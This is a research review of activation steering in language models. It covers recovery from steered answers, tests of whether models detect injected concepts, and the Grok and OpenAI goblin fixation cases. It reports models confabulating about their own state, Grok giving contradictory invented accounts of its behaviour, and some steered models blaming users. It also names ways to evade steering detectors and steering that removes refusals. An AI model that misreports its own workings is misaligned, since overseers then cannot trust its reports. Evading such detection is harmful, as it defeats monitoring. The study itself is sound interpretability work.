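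In 146 restarts, the features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as they were in answers that had been on-topic from the start. Off-topic text alone might activate them, so this doesn't show that they predict a restart. A comparison with off-topic answers that never recovered would be more informative.

The prompt's effect was largest in Llama 3.3 and generally smaller in smaller models. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the instruction may just make phrases such as "wait" more likely, without strengthening any internal monitor. The table gives this some support, since only about half of the restarts in every row improved the answer, however common restarts were. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on invented examples of answers that go wrong and recover, it restarted more often, but its success rate stayed flat.

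The push seems to limit how often a correction works, since success rose to 95 per cent when the researchers removed the push. When they tested different strengths, success was highest, at 83 per cent, with a push somewhat weaker than usual, but that figure rests on about six answers. Stronger pushes led to repetition. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models trained to detect steering became more susceptible to it, so getting better at noticing a push does not always help a model resist it.

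### Size, design or training

Only one of the five models restarted often, and it differed from the others in training as well as size, so the results don't establish that size determines whether a model resists steering. The researchers also steered it at an earlier layer, 41 per cent of the way through the model, compared with 48 to 62 per cent in the others. They chose that layer partly because it gave clearer results. Steering earlier leaves more layers in which the model can counteract the push.

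The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test which suggests that resistance to steering depends on model size. Its author asked Gemma 3 models what kind of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering them towards "owl". The smaller models could be made to give the wrong answer, but the larger ones became incoherent first. Unlike models that return to the question, the larger ones did not restart their answers, and the author suspects that they simply store facts in more places. A commenter on the post recalls that Golden Gate Claude often tried to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded.

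The evidence for training is better. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the data that developers use to turn models into assistants. In the usual datasets, the median example contained none. In two datasets for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170. Further training on only 5,306 examples of error correction cut the blind spot by 76 per cent. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that models have a direction linked to backtracking before they are trained to reason at length, but pushing it causes backtracking only after that training.

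### Reasoning models

If training matters this much, reasoning models should be better at returning to the question. Tests that insert text instead of pushing a concept have produced conflicting results.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, replaced or added to single steps in the reasoning of nine models. Most of the models recovered nearly every time, and larger ones generally did better. When a paragraph about the end of slavery appeared in the middle of a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the passage was about the Civil War, and went back to the numbers. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences.

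*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found much less recovery. The models were good at recognising irrelevant reasoning when asked about it. But when the researchers put the same text at the start of the models' own reasoning, the models often continued it, and accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent. With short insertions, the largest models did worse than the smallest. The researchers read 30 failures by a 70-billion-parameter model. In 29 of them the model expressed doubt, but about details of the wrong problem. Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

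The position of the inserted text probably explains much of the conflict. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted models that had already begun to reason correctly about problems they could solve, and earlier interruptions did more harm. In the work of Yang and colleagues, the irrelevant text came before the models had written anything about the real question. Steering is usually closer to this second case because it acts from the first word of the answer.

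Reasoning seems to help if the reasoning itself is not steered. *TrustMI* (2026) steered a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless tasks. Steering lowered the model's score by 14.6 points when it answered directly, but by only 5.0 points when it first reasoned without steering. This fits the finding that on-topic text already in the context helps a model withstand steering.

Reasoning can also produce more elaborate confabulations. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), researchers steered two reasoning models towards a different decision on a test of tool use. Both models changed their decisions more than 53 per cent of the time, and their reasoning mostly invented support for the new decision or overrode the task's constraints.

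*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports the most complete failure to return to the question. Ou altered the activations of six reasoning models while they read a request for a haiku, but not while they wrote. In the four models whose poems Ou scored, 99 per cent of the haikus were about the inserted topic. When the prompt included a warning, even one that named the real topic, the models wrote a haiku about only the real topic in under 5 per cent of cases. When the warning named the real topic, one model blamed the user in 46 per cent of its reasoning passages, for example by inventing a correction from the user.

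This edit differs from ordinary steering, which stays on throughout the answer. Ordinary steering didn't reproduce the effect in Ou's tests, where weak pushes left the topic unchanged and strong ones mostly produced repetition. McKenzie and colleagues pushed the answer away from the question, but the model could still check its text against that question. Ou's edit seems to have changed what the model treated as the question, so an off-topic haiku would have passed the same check. In single trials with edits to the language or form of the answer, a follow-up message stating the real request brought the answer back, though the model's reasoning still described the message as a change of mind by the user.

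## Can a model report that a concept has been injected?

A model can sometimes report that a concept has been injected, but it often names the wrong one. When a steered model stops and restarts an off-topic answer, it may have noticed the problem by reading its own text, as an outsider could. To test whether a model has information about the injection itself, researchers ask about it before it has affected the model's text. Under favourable conditions, several models then report many of the injections and almost never report one when there was none. Researchers disagree about what these models detect.

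### The injected-thought test

In 2025, Lindsey introduced a test of whether a model can report a concept that researchers have added to its activations. In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In the injection trials, Lindsey uses ordinary steering, adding a concept vector to the residual stream from just before this question until the end of the answer.

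Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model claims to detect a thought before, or together with, its first mention of the concept. This rule excludes cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. For example, Golden Gate Claude could have written three sentences about the bridge, read them back and correctly concluded that something was wrong with itself, but a stranger could have concluded the same from that text. If the answer opens with "yes", the model has not yet written anything from which it could infer the injection, so the information must come from its activations.

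Asking a yes-or-no question also prevents the model from succeeding just because the injection makes a particular word more likely. A model steered towards "love" and asked what it is thinking about might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" for that reason alone. But there is no obvious reason why a vector for "love" would make "yes" more likely than "no". To answer yes only in trials with an injection, the model has to compute something about its own activations, such as whether they fit the rest of the conversation. Lindsey wants to show that the model represents its state as a state ("a thought about love") before it answers, but he acknowledges that the test provides only indirect evidence.

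### Results for Claude and newer models

Lindsey tested vectors for 50 words at a range of layers and at four strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly available Claude models never claimed to detect one. In some failed trials, the concept appeared in the model's answer even though the model did not report detecting it. In one trial with a vector for the ocean, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

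The 20 per cent figure is rough. With 50 trials per setting, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent. Picking the best of many settings also tends to exaggerate success. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

Telling the model what to look for also helped a great deal. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

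Anthropic has since replaced these models. Its *System Card* (September 2026) presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two forms of the company's most capable model at the time, so the results for Opus 4.1 are a poor guide to current versions of Claude. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on Claude without access to its activations, so they use models with downloadable weights.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) applies the test to models that accept images as well as text. In 34.7 per cent of trials, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 detected and named the injected concept without claiming to see it in the picture. For comparison, the researchers also injected concepts but asked only for the main object in the picture and the first word that came to mind. The model then named the concept in 3.3 per cent of trials, so its success on the test wasn't due only to the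 injection making the word more likely.

### Does the push simply favour "yes"?

Lindsey tested whether injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question. He asked 20 questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the injections didn't produce more "yes" answers. He also considered whether the model might say yes just to be able to talk about the concept. When he invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18 per cent.

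However, counting answers to obvious questions can miss a bias towards "yes". If a push raises the log-odds of "yes" by 4, a probability of 5 per cent becomes 74 per cent, but a probability of 0.001 per cent becomes only 0.05 per cent. The same bias could change the answer to an unfamiliar question about injected thoughts without visibly affecting answers to a question about breathing underwater.

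*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing log-odds directly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With a strong push at the first layer, the model appeared to detect injections with 97.3 per cent accuracy, after an adjustment for its usual preference for "no". But the push raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.19 on the question about injection and by 3.22 on factual questions. The two shifts were almost identical at all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so a general shift toward "yes" accounted for the apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same result for this model.

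Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on two larger models, Qwen 3 (235 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion), and found little general tendency to say yes. Stricter controls that resembled the original prompt still revealed bias in Qwen, which at many layers was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

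Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where this didn't happen. Even there, at one setting, Qwen answered in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of coherent answers, it also affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at those layers, so suggestion probably explains some of the reports, but not all of them.

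*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers another argument against simple bias. If detection depended on a single direction that favours "yes", a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger it. The researchers injected the difference between pairs of easily detected concepts, in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection. This rules out a single "yes" direction, but not a loss of confidence in "no", which disturbances in many directions could cause.

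### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Detection means reporting that there was an injection, and identification means naming the concept. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model did both. Lederman and Mahowald scored them separately for 821 concepts and found that detection was much more common than identification. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its intelligible answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent at any layer. Neither reported an injection in the control trials, although there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

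The models often gave the same wrong answer. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8 per cent of these cases it said "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. It seems to be a typical word for Qwen, which gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name a word. The other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

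Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, correct answers result from ordinary steering. After the model answers "yes", it has to name a concept, and the injection sometimes makes the correct word more likely than "apple".

Three further experiments support this:

- **A hint.** In the original test, the model answers the explanation with "Ok". Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". In Qwen, this raised identification by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4. Without an injection, the odd reply alone never led either model to report one.
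- **An early stop.** Ending the injection before Qwen began its answer had little effect on detection. With injections in the later half of the network, however, the model mentioned the right concept much less often.
- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, as if the push needed time to overcome the default.

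The "apple" result is weaker evidence than it appears. If a model had partial access to the concept, some of its wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "wave" for "ocean". But Lederman and Mahowald told the grading model to be "extremely lenient", so it may have counted near misses as correct. Also, with injections at earlier layers, stopping the push before the answer made no clear difference to how often Qwen mentioned the right concept, so some information about the concept must have survived in what the model had already computed.

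Other models show the same separation between detecting an injection and naming the concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reported 61 per cent of concept injections and 9 per cent of random ones, and never reported one when nothing was injected. It named the right concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials, compared with 8.7 per cent when the researchers injected a concept and asked for the first word that came to mind.

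A model can also name an injected concept when there is no evidence that it noticed the injection. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tests Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models that carry information forward in a running memory. The researchers wrote the start of each answer, which said that the model detected an injected thought about a certain word, and stopped just before the word itself. They then checked which next word the model gave the highest probability. It was the injected word in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron. The researchers note that this doesn't show either model would have noticed the injection unaided.

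### A default "no" and how injections remove it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed account of how detection works inside a model. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of the 62 in Gemma 3. At the strength they mostly used, the model reported about 39 per cent of the injections, but the rate varied by concept, from 97 per cent for "trees" to zero for "monuments". To find the cause, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but break the computation in a feed-forward part of the network into features.

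They found that the model answers "no" by default. Features in the later layers, which they call gates, make "no" more likely and are most active when nothing has been injected. Features in the layers just after the injection, called evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, as a geological feature does to "granite", while others respond to many. Each of the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers has little effect alone, but together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to report an injection.

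The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When they injected a concept but set the main gates back to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Identification fell less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, in trials where the researchers supplied the "yes". They also copied the gate activity from injection trials into trials without an injection, which made the model report an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of them.

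Detection worked best when concepts were injected at middle layers, while identification improved towards the late layers. The researchers conclude that the two rely on largely separate mechanisms, which would help explain the "apple" answers. Many different concepts suppress the same few gates, so the state of the gates indicates that something is unusual but carries little information about what it is.

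The ability to detect an injected concept arises late in training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, has published versions from each stage of its training. It couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from those without after learning to imitate good answers, but it could after direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

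The researchers then trained the earlier version of OLMo in several ways to see which part of the method mattered.

| Further training of OLMo | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | +14.4 points |
| Preference pairs, shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Preference pairs, reversed | −21.8 points |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 points |

The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter most. The subject of the training data mattered much less, since training on pairs from any one subject area gave the model some ability to detect injections.

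Other parts of assistant training may hide this ability. When the researchers removed the direction Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this suppresses both correct and false reports.

In another experiment, researchers trained a single constant vector to improve the model's reports. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly identifying the concept by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. The researchers take this as evidence that the model already had the ability. But the training examples taught the model to give this kind of report, so the gain doesn't show how much it could have reported before.

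### Signals that the answer denies

A model can answer "no" even when its middle layers favour "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model therefore had to rely on what it had stored about the earlier text. The probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one, so the answers alone would have suggested that the model had not detected the injection.

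They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to earlier layers, to see which answer was more likely at each layer. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, injection often multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by between 10 and 1,000. On ordinary factual questions, injection lowered these odds, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the pattern.

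An intermediate layer's preference for "yes" is an unfinished computation that later layers may justifiably revise, so it doesn't establish that these models know about the injection and hide it. The default "no" in Gemma is a plausible explanation for the late drop, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether their model uses the same mechanism.

The prompt strongly affected the answers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added an explanation of how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without. Other results make it doubtful that the model had learned how to examine itself. The most accurate combination of prompts paired a vague question about whether some concept seemed prominent with meaningless filler text. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model,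 the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

The evidence against a general bias is also less clear here. On factual questions with obvious answers, the injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points, but those probabilities started so close to 0 or 100 per cent that a large change in log-odds could have gone unnoticed. On trick questions, where the model was less sure, the injections changed the probability by up to 25.8 points. But random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the content of the vector matters.

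The model also retained information about which concept had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to see which number it favoured. They then calculated the mutual information between the injected concepts and the model's choices, which would be zero if the two were unrelated and 3.17 bits if they always matched. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model nearly always chose correctly for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread".

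This seems to contradict the view that models don't detect the content of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of a push can persist without the model recognising them as such, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on their evidence. Information about the concept was greatest under a prompt with which the model couldn't tell injection trials from the others at all. A model may therefore be able to use information about a concept to pick it from a list but not to report an injection.

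### An injection, or just something unusual?

Even a reliable "yes" doesn't show that a model can detect changes to its activations specifically. In Lindsey's test, every injection also makes the trial unusual, so a model that only detects that something is unusual would score just as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* separates these two abilities by adding trials without an injection, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

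Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 32 billion did well in the original version of the test, but they often reported an injection in these new trials too. The researchers then had the models choose between an injection, a manipulation of the text, and neither. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma 3 passed the original version but failed this one too. Similarly, when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrongly told their model that they had fine-tuned its weights, it did about as well as when they correctly described an injection.

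*Can LLMs Introspect?* concludes that the reports could come from a general sensitivity to irregularity, not that models are incapable of introspection. It compares this with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Such a rule could be very accurate, but few people would call that introspection.

Hahami and colleagues argue for partial introspection, based on tasks that a model can't solve just by favouring "yes". They gave the small Llama model ten sentences and injected a concept into one of them. The model picked the right sentence in up to 88 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

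These results show that the model can use information about where and how strongly researchers pushed it, even though its "yes" answers were uninformative. But the results depend on pushing in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance when researchers pushed in later ones. Such an early push may act much like a change to the words of the sentence. The model could then pick out the odd sentence without distinguishing a change in its activations from a change in the text.

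### Training models to detect steering

If models detect injections poorly by default, developers could train them to detect them better. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven models on injections of 500 concepts, mixed with ordinary instructions and with trials where the right answer was that there was no concept to detect. It then tested the models on 121 new concepts. It also steered five of the models towards specific wrong answers to 150 factual questions, before and after the training.

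| Model | Detection | Identification | Steered to the wrong answer, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

None of the models reported an injection in trials without one. Before training, none of them detected more than about 8 per cent of injections, so both detection and identification improved greatly. But the training used pushes at a single token, whereas ordinary steering usually acts on every token of an answer.

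The models had learned to recognise a particular kind of vector. They were trained on vectors computed as differences of averages, and Gemma 2 also detected vectors from other methods if they pointed in a similar direction. It missed nearly all vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of examples varies most, so someone could use that method to steer the model undetected. Earlier text that emphasised a different concept misled Gemma 2 more than a false suggestion in the question did. With such text, it identified the injected concept correctly in only 70 per cent of trials.

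Training also made the models worse in other ways. Gemma's score fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent on MMLU and from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent on school mathematics problems. Without any steering, the larger Qwen model complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests after training, up from 1 per cent before. Reducing the weight changes by a tenth restored some of Gemma's lost ability without reducing detection, so a better balance between the two may be possible.

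### Why noticing a push doesn't stop confabulation

A correct "yes" can lead to confabulation. The next question is what the thought is about, and a model that has detected something unusual without identifying it must either admit this or guess. Qwen's answer "apple" is fluent and specific but usually wrong. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

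Even when a model names the right concept, the rest of its description may be invented. One of Lindsey's examples used a vector for text in capital letters. Claude correctly connected the injection with loudness or shouting, but also described it as "overly intense" and as standing out unnaturally. Lindsey notes that the experiment confirms only that the model detected the injection and identified the basic concept. Lindsey had told the model in the prompt to expect a foreign thought, so it could easily have made up such details.

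In ordinary use, people don't ask a model about injected thoughts. A request to name a pelican gives a steered model no reason to report anything unusual, and Claude rarely reported an injected concept unless someone had explained the test. The gates in Gemma control whether it answers "no" when asked about injection, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they also remove false details from an answer about pelicans.

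The results for trained models support this separation. According to the researchers, training creates a signal that the model can put into words but that doesn't feed back into the computation to cancel the push. They also blame the fine-tuning, which may have damaged the model's store of facts and its tendency to refuse. These explanations are plausible but hard to distinguish, because every model that learned to detect steering had also been fine-tuned.

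In this case, training a model to notice the push improved detection but also widened the range of strengths at which it confabulates. At the strongest push, 55 per cent of the untrained Qwen model's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent under the same pushes, but often gave the wrong answers that the researchers had steered them towards.

The activations that could let a model detect an injection can also make it treat an intrusive word as intended, as happened with "bread" in the forced-word experiment. The two effects were strongest at different layers, so whether a model reports a concept as foreign or claims it as its own may depend on the layer where it is injected and what the user asks.

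*Steering Awareness* suggests training models to answer correctly despite a push, instead of only reporting it. The paper does not establish whether a model could learn this and still detect steering well.

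## What can outsiders infer when a model keeps returning to one subject?

Most people who come across a manipulated model see only its answers. They can't read its activations or, usually, its instructions. The answers may show that something is wrong, but they rarely show whether the cause is an instruction, a fault in training or a push on a concept. In two public cases, people noticed a model's fixation from its text, and the cause became known only when the company checked its own records.

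### Grok and South Africa

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts that tag it on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it brought up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to the unfounded claim that white farmers in South Africa are being killed in an organised campaign. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quotes a reply to a user who had asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered the question and then, without any transition, wrote a paragraph about farm attacks and an anti-apartheid song.

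While xAI stayed silent, 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* asked two AI researchers to guess the cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought someone had added text about white genocide to the system prompt. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but suggested that the cause could instead be fine-tuning that had made the model apply a new pattern too widely, or a deliberate adjustment like the one behind Golden Gate Claude.

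Guzdial's reasons were that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and would have taken much longer. The first reason doesn't hold in general, since training on one odd text about hurricanes was enough to make a model apply "vermilion" to human skin. The second is better, but it depends on the timing of the incident, not on anything in the replies.

According to Newsday, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck said Grok's answers were clearly "hard-coded", because chatbot output normally varies and Grok kept making nearly identical points. Such similarity suggests a strong influence, but several kinds of influence can produce it. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), for example, stronger steering consistently made a model's responses less diverse.

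Late on 15 May, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on. Its explanation is plausible because an edited prompt takes effect at once and is easy to undo. But the same is true of a steering vector, so outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

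### Grok's account of itself

Reporters who also asked Grok for an explanation got several. On the Wednesday of the incident, it replied that it "appears I was instructed" to address the subject, according to CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). By Thursday morning, its answer to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. Its answer to Nolan and Smith was that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the claim as real. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025) quotes another version, in which a fine-tuning update had "over-weighted" the topic's embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model.

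If xAI's statement is true, Grok's answers about an instruction were roughly right, and its answer about fine-tuning was fluent, technical and made up. But a reader who had only Grok's answers couldn't have known which to believe.

A model can more easily report a prompt than a push on an internal concept, because a prompt is text in its input that it can sometimes repeat accurately. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the wording of the change. The wording may have been genuine, though Platformer warns against trusting it.

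Grok could also have inferred an instruction from what others had written, since its Wednesday answer to CNBC cited posts by X users and news reports about its own behaviour. Lindsey designed his test for injected thoughts to exclude this kind of inference. The wording of a question can also suggest the answer, and CNBC asked whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss the subject. Once xAI had restored the old prompt, Grok could no longer read the instruction, so any later account of it could only be a reconstruction.

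Even with the prompt in place, a model can follow an instruction without describing it correctly. After another episode, in July 2025, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quoted Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, as saying that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

A better test would have been to ask for the instruction in many new conversations, with web search switched off, while Grok was still raising the subject. If every conversation had produced the same unusual sentence, that sentence would probably have been in the input. The test would also have needed a control, such as asking about instructions on a subject Grok had not been raising. If Grok had reported those instructions too, it would just have been agreeing with the question.

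### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the second case, in which the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often over a period of months, mostly in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

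OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. A single goblin in a metaphor doesn't stand out the way a bridge in a pretzel recipe does, so the habit became noticeable only through repetition.

When the creatures became even more common in GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. The Nerdy system prompt, the most obvious possible cause, told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, but the passages that OpenAI quotes from it don't mention goblins.

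The company's training records suggested a different cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI compared the scores of answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with a goblin or gremlin. Training used this score only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because developers reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and also raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

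This evidence is fairly strong, though all of it comes from OpenAI. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. They increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality but had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Both changes fit the explanation. Repeating the training without the faulty score and counting the goblins would be a more decisive test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

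OpenAI publishes the instructions for its coding agent, Codex. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that these instructions included a rule against GPT-5.5 talking about goblins or the other creatures on a list. Outsiders could infer that the company had a problem with the model mentioning goblins, but the instructions contained only the attempted fix, not the cause.

### Why the same text fits several causes

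An instruction, further training or weak steering could each make a rare word 175 per cent more likely. That rise adds about 1.0 to the word's log-odds, similar to the effects of priming. The causes can also combine, since the effects of prompts and steering add up in log-odds, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

In the goblin case, training created the habit and the Nerdy prompt brought it out, but the habit then appeared without the prompt. An outsider who compared personalities would have found a huge difference between them and might reasonably have blamed the prompt.

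Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can leave a fairly constant shift in its activations towards that subject, even on unrelated text, and this shift can act something like a steering vector. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on subjects such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and the original model it was tuned from on unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, it wrote about its training subject even when the request was unrelated. A model trained to love cats, for example, mentioned a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

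The activations themselves do differ between a prompted model and a pushed one. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as a steered model. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the activations they can produce are separate points in a continuous space. There is essentially no chance that adding a vector to one of these points gives exactly another.

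They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models. Their method tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches the target, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time.

A reader of the text can't use this to tell the two apart. The theorem rules out an exact match, but Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come. Much of the difference between two sets of activations also disappears when a model turns them into words. In the same paper, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters complied with 16 per cent of harmful requests without any intervention. Steering it away from refusal raised the figure to 98 per cent, and forcing its answer to begin with "Here" raised it to 96 per cent.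 In a model with special safety training, the forced word never worked, but steering still succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

Steering may also leave subtler traces in the text. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that a prompt strongly affects the activations at some tokens and barely affects others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. An intrusive subject might therefore be spread more evenly through a steered answer than through a prompted one. But Heyman and Vandeputte used their finding to build a steering method that imitates prompts, and it worked better than existing ones. If developers adopt such methods, any such trace would become harder to find.

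Outsiders can still narrow down the causes by changing what they control. xAI said the modification affected the prompt of the bot on X. A user could have asked Grok the same questions through another service to see whether South Africa still came up. If it didn't, the cause was probably specific to the bot on X, such as its prompt, though a separately steered or fine-tuned copy of the model would give the same result.

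### How many answers it takes to notice

Some fixations are obvious from a few answers, without a statistical test. Suppose a subject that normally comes up in 1 of 1,000 unrelated answers now comes up in half of them. In a set of ten answers, it will appear in three or more of them about 95 per cent of the time. At the normal rate, that would happen in only about one in eight million sets. The number of answers matters much more for a weaker habit like the goblins.

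The following example is an illustration. It takes the 175 per cent rise from OpenAI but assumes a made-up starting rate of 1 answer in 1,000, so the new rate is 2.75 in 1,000. Someone who reads 100 answers from the changed model has a 76 per cent chance of not seeing the word at all. To detect the change reliably, an outsider needs about

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

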